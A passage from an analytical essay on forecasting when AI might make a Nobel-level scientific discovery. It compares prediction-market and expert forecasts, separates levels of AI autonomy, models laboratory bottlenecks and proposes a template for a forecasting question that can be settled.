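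A forecast that an AI will win the prize is partly a forecast about the prize's rules. At present only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible. University of Bath's *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries* (2024) quotes Nobel's will, which leaves the science prizes to "the person" behind the most important discovery. On Metaculus, a quarter of the probability falls before the end of November 2029 and 13.6 per cent falls after 2199. Someone could expect AI to make a dozen Nobel-level discoveries by 2040 and still choose a date after 2199, if they thought committees would always honour the people behind the system. The median was December 2041 in November 2025, according to a list of related questions beside *When will a Nobel Prize be awarded for COVID19-related accomplishments?* (2021), and has since moved earlier. But the site counted 70 forecasters both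 times, so a few people changing their minds could explain the shift.

Commenters on the Manifold market asked whether AlphaFold already counted, in which case the answer was yes from the start. The 86 per cent price therefore reflects both traders' beliefs about AI and their guesses about how the market's creator will settle the question.

### One proof, two answers

LEAP's experts gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027. One of them cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from having anything serious to contribute. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 15 months later.

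Events with a 10 per cent chance do happen, so this case does not prove that the experts were badly calibrated. Some of the doubters' reasons now look wrong, such as the claim that AI's new results in mathematics would be very easy for top mathematicians. Their procedural reasons still hold, because Clay waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. It could not pay out before September 2028 even if OpenAI's announcement counted as publication.

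The proof probably satisfies LEAP's criterion that AI's contribution was "likely not producible without AI". That criterion is close to the delay test, and the rival mathematicians nearest to a solution were also using LLMs. It is much less clear that the proof satisfies the Metaculus question, because OpenAI's staff steered the agents. A forecaster could have put 90 per cent on the LEAP question and 10 per cent on the Metaculus question without contradiction.

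### Four events behind one sentence

The sentence "AI will make a Nobel-level discovery by 2035" is ambiguous in the same way, and at least four different events could make it true. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Event | What people still do | King's level | Probability by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People win a prize for work that depended on an AI tool | Nearly everything except the tool's task | 1 | 100% (it happened in 2024) |
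| AI first proposes the central idea of a Nobel-level discovery | Choose the question, and often run the tests and judge the results | 2 or 3 | 60% |
| AI makes the discovery within a domain that people set | Set the goal, the budget and the limits | 4 | 24% |
| AI makes the discovery with no human part | Nothing in the process of discovery | 5 | 2% |

A discovery with no human part would also meet the looser conditions for an AI-proposed idea, so the probabilities cannot rise from one row to the next. The easiest way to keep them consistent is to estimate each as a share of the one above. Many groups already ask LLMs for hypotheses, and some fields have many published results that nobody has combined, so 60 per cent for an AI-proposed discovery is defensible. The main doubt is whether anyone could recognise its importance by 2035. Given such a discovery, the chance that an AI system also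 formed the narrower questions and ran the programme might be 40 per cent, since laboratory systems are still at Level 3. That gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 per cent.

The last step, in which a system chooses its own field, depends more on institutions than on ability, because whoever pays for a laboratory usually decides what it studies. If one in ten Level 4 discoveries came from a system that had also chosen its field unaided, the result would be 2.4 per cent. This figure could stay low even if AI became much better than people at science.

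Suppose Ana and Ben both accept every number in the table. Ana credits a discovery to AI if AI had the idea, so she says AI will probably make a Nobel-level discovery by 2035. Ben credits it to AI only if people did no more than set the domain, so he says it probably won't. They agree about what LLMs can do, and their forecasts differ only because they define an AI discovery differently.

Matching forecasts can also hide disagreement. If two people each say 30 per cent, but one means a discovery that AI proposed and the other means one with no human part, they almost certainly disagree. Any discovery with no human part is also one that AI proposed, so the second person must give AI-proposed discovery at least 30 per cent, and probably much more.

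Some public disagreements look like Ana and Ben's. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Scientific American that he supports claims that AI can accelerate science, but he thinks the idea of a machine making a Nobel-worthy discovery without human scientists is hype. He could accept high probabilities for the upper rows of the table and a very low one for the last row. King is closer to Kambhampati on the next decade than his "almost certain" would suggest. If King's range of 10 to 50 years meant that every year from 2035 to 2075 was equally likely, the chance would be close to zero by 2035 and about 38 per cent by 2050. King probably did not mean the range so literally, since he also describes progress towards the 2050 goal as "ahead of schedule".

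### What limits the rate of discovery

The bottleneck also differs between the two pictures. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists who can each direct two projects a year with AI's help, and laboratories that can run 3,000 projects a year. In the tool picture, the field completes 2,000 projects, because every project needs a person to choose and judge it. More laboratories would not increase that number, but 500 more scientists would raise it to 3,000. In the autonomous-scientist picture, agents can direct as many projects as the available computing allows, so laboratories limit the field to 3,000 projects, however many scientists it has.

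In this example, having AI direct projects instead of scientists raises output by only half. A tenfold increase, from 2,000 projects to 20,000, would also require nearly seven times as much laboratory capacity. Institutions' spending would show which limit applied. They will compete hardest for experienced scientists with good judgement if the tool picture is right, and for robots, instruments and computing if the autonomous-scientist picture is right. In many fields, salaries and waiting times for equipment are public enough for a forecaster to follow.

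Amodei's forecast of 50 years of progress in 5, or 100 in 10, implies progress about ten times as fast as usual. At that rate, the 100-week project in the earlier example would take 10 weeks. Even with every saving considered there, including faster analysis and planning, fewer experiments, and robots working at night, the project would be only 6.7 times faster.

More laboratories would increase the number of discoveries, but some discoveries depend on earlier ones. If a decades-long advance consists of ten discoveries, each taking five years and depending on the one before, then compressing 50 years into 5 means making each in six months. Extra laboratories help only if they shorten the steps. So "decades compressed" could mean that biologists learn ten times as many things a year, which more equipment might achieve, or that they reach the last in a long series of dependent discoveries ten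 times sooner, which is much harder. Amodei's examples of measuring and editing techniques that biologists could have found earlier suggest he expects AI to shorten the time between steps as well.

Somebody also has to be willing to pay for the tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that scientists are unlikely to test AI-generated hypotheses without good reason to expect a finding. Better evidence that AI's proposals succeed would alone speed up discovery, because more laboratories would test them.

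LEAP's forecasts for medicine are cautious. The experts expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 5 per cent of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2030 and 25 per cent in 2040. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions, gave 45 per cent for 2040. A drug discovered in 2028 might not reach patients until about 2040, so a low sales figure in 2030 would be little evidence against Amodei. The forecasters also disagreed about whether a drug found with ordinary statistical methods counts as AI-discovered, so the same sales could produce a high or a low figure.

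### Why the 2026 prizes say little about current AI

In October 2026 the three Nobel science prizes went to work that people had done long before ChatGPT. CityNews' *A list of this year's Nobel Prize winners* (2026) gives the winners. Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel won the medicine prize for optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on and off. Hegemann and Nagel had identified the light-sensitive proteins it relies on by 2003, and Deisseroth's group used one to control neurons in 2005. Francis Halzen won the physics prize for the idea of using Antarctic ice as a detector for neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with anything. Researchers using the finished detector, IceCube, first reported high-energy neutrinos from beyond the solar system in 2013.

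Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai shared the chemistry prize for reactions that favour one of a molecule's two mirror-image forms. In 1995 Soai reported asymmetric autocatalysis, in which a reaction's product speeds up the formation of more molecules with the same handedness.

By these dates, the prizes came 21, 13 and 31 years after the work. With a typical delay of about 20 years, a Nobel-level discovery made by an AI system in 2026 would win around 2046. Yaghi told Grove that AI will not shorten this wait much, because a committee has to know that a result is not "just a flash in the pan". The delay varies a great deal, though, and the prize for AlphaFold 2 came after only about four years. In 2021, the median Metaculus forecast for a prize for work related to Covid-19 was August 2027, and the prize came in October 2023. But even that prize honoured research from 2005, on modifying RNA so that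 it could later be used in vaccines.

Awards in 2026 would have looked the same whether autonomous AI scientists were two years away or would never exist, so they should not change a forecast in either direction. The history of the IceCube detector is more informative. Halzen was promoting the idea in the 1980s, and engineers finished the detector in 2010. An AI with the same idea would still have needed people to drill kilometres into the ice and pay for the equipment, so doubling the number of good ideas would not have doubled the pace.

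### Which observations should change a forecast

An observation should raise a forecast only if it is more likely when the event is coming than when it is not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 24 per cent chance to a Nobel-level discovery by AI within a domain that people set. The odds are 24 to 76, or 0.32. She then learns of something that would happen 60 per cent of the time if such a discovery were coming and 20 per cent of the time otherwise. She multiplies the odds by 3, the ratio of 60 to 20, and gets 0.95, or a probability of 49 per cent. The 2026 awards were equally likely either way, so her forecast would stay at 24 per cent after them.

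| Observation | Event it makes more likely |
|---|---|
| In a blinded trial, AI's candidates succeed more often than experts' best guesses | AI proposes a Nobel-level discovery |
| A robot laboratory finds that its instruments cannot answer a question, asks for a new measurement, and other laboratories confirm the result | AI makes one within a set domain |
| An AI team that sets its own agenda beats a human-led team given equal time and computing | AI makes one within a set domain, mainly in computational fields |
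| Agents given money but no field choose problems that specialists later call important | AI makes one with no human part |
| Another prize for the makers of an AI tool | None of them |

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) forecasts the contest between AI-led and human-led teams only for research on AI models. If OpenAI met its 2028 target for an automated researcher, that would also be weaker evidence about chemistry than about machine learning. Counts of papers that use AI are weak evidence in any field, because they could rise under either picture. LEAP's experts expected the share of such papers in physics, materials science and medicine to rise from 3 per cent in 2022 to about 30 per cent in 2030.

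A forecaster who looks only at complete projects may also notice progress too late, because success rates on single steps show it earlier. Doug Downey's team at the Allen Institute for AI tested 57 agents, which completed specific research tasks about 70 per cent of the time but whole projects only 1 per cent of the time. As in the ten-step study described earlier, failures on single steps compound. If each step succeeds 70 per cent of the time, a chain of 13 independent steps succeeds about 1 per cent of the time, and raising the rate to 95 per cent a step lifts that to about half. The agents were from 2025 or earlier, and real steps are not independent, but the calculation shows how success on whole projects could stay near zero for years and then rise quickly.

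### A template for a question that can be settled

State of AI Report graded its earlier prediction that agents would make "a meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end" as partly right. Three groups had reported discoveries, but people disagreed about their significance. The prediction came with good rules about human input. According to its article *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?*, a person may choose the broad domain and provide physical access but "cannot quietly supply the central idea". However, the prediction did not name a judge to decide whether a discovery was meaningful.

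Manifold's *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize* was easy to resolve, because anyone could check the winners on the Nobel website. But a clear question can still be hard to forecast, and traders gave 43 per cent on 20 September 2024, less than three weeks before the award. Forecasts of Nobel-level discoveries need another judge, because waiting for the committee would take decades.

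| Item | What the question must specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level | A level and the scale it comes from | King's Level 4 or above |
| Permitted human input | What people may and may not supply | They may set the domain, pay, maintain equipment, enforce safety and do bench work on the AI's instructions; they may not supply the question, central hypothesis, decisive experiment or main interpretation |
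| Judge of importance | Who decides, and by what standard | Nine specialists with no ties to the developer, who compare the finding with past prize-winning work |
| Deadline | A date for the discovery and a later one for the verdict | Published by 31 December 2035; verdict by 31 December 2037 |

The panel needs a consistent standard. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, looks for usefulness, impact, and whether a discovery leads to further understanding. Each specialist could compare the finding with 20 prize-winning discoveries in the same field on those three points, without knowing what part AI played. If the finding won at least a quarter of the comparisons, it would count as Nobel-level. A higher bar, such as half, would exclude many discoveries that won the prize. The two years before the verdict give other laboratories time to repeat the experiments, and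 a finding that nobody had reproduced by then would not count.

The full example question is whether an AI system at King's Level 4 or above will publish, by the end of 2035, a discovery in physics, chemistry or medicine that the panel judges, by the end of 2037, to be Nobel-level. The answer should be no if the developer does not publish its prompts and interventions. Lowering the level to 2 and letting people choose the research question and run the tests would turn the example into the question Ana was answering. Including mathematics would require a different comparison, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.
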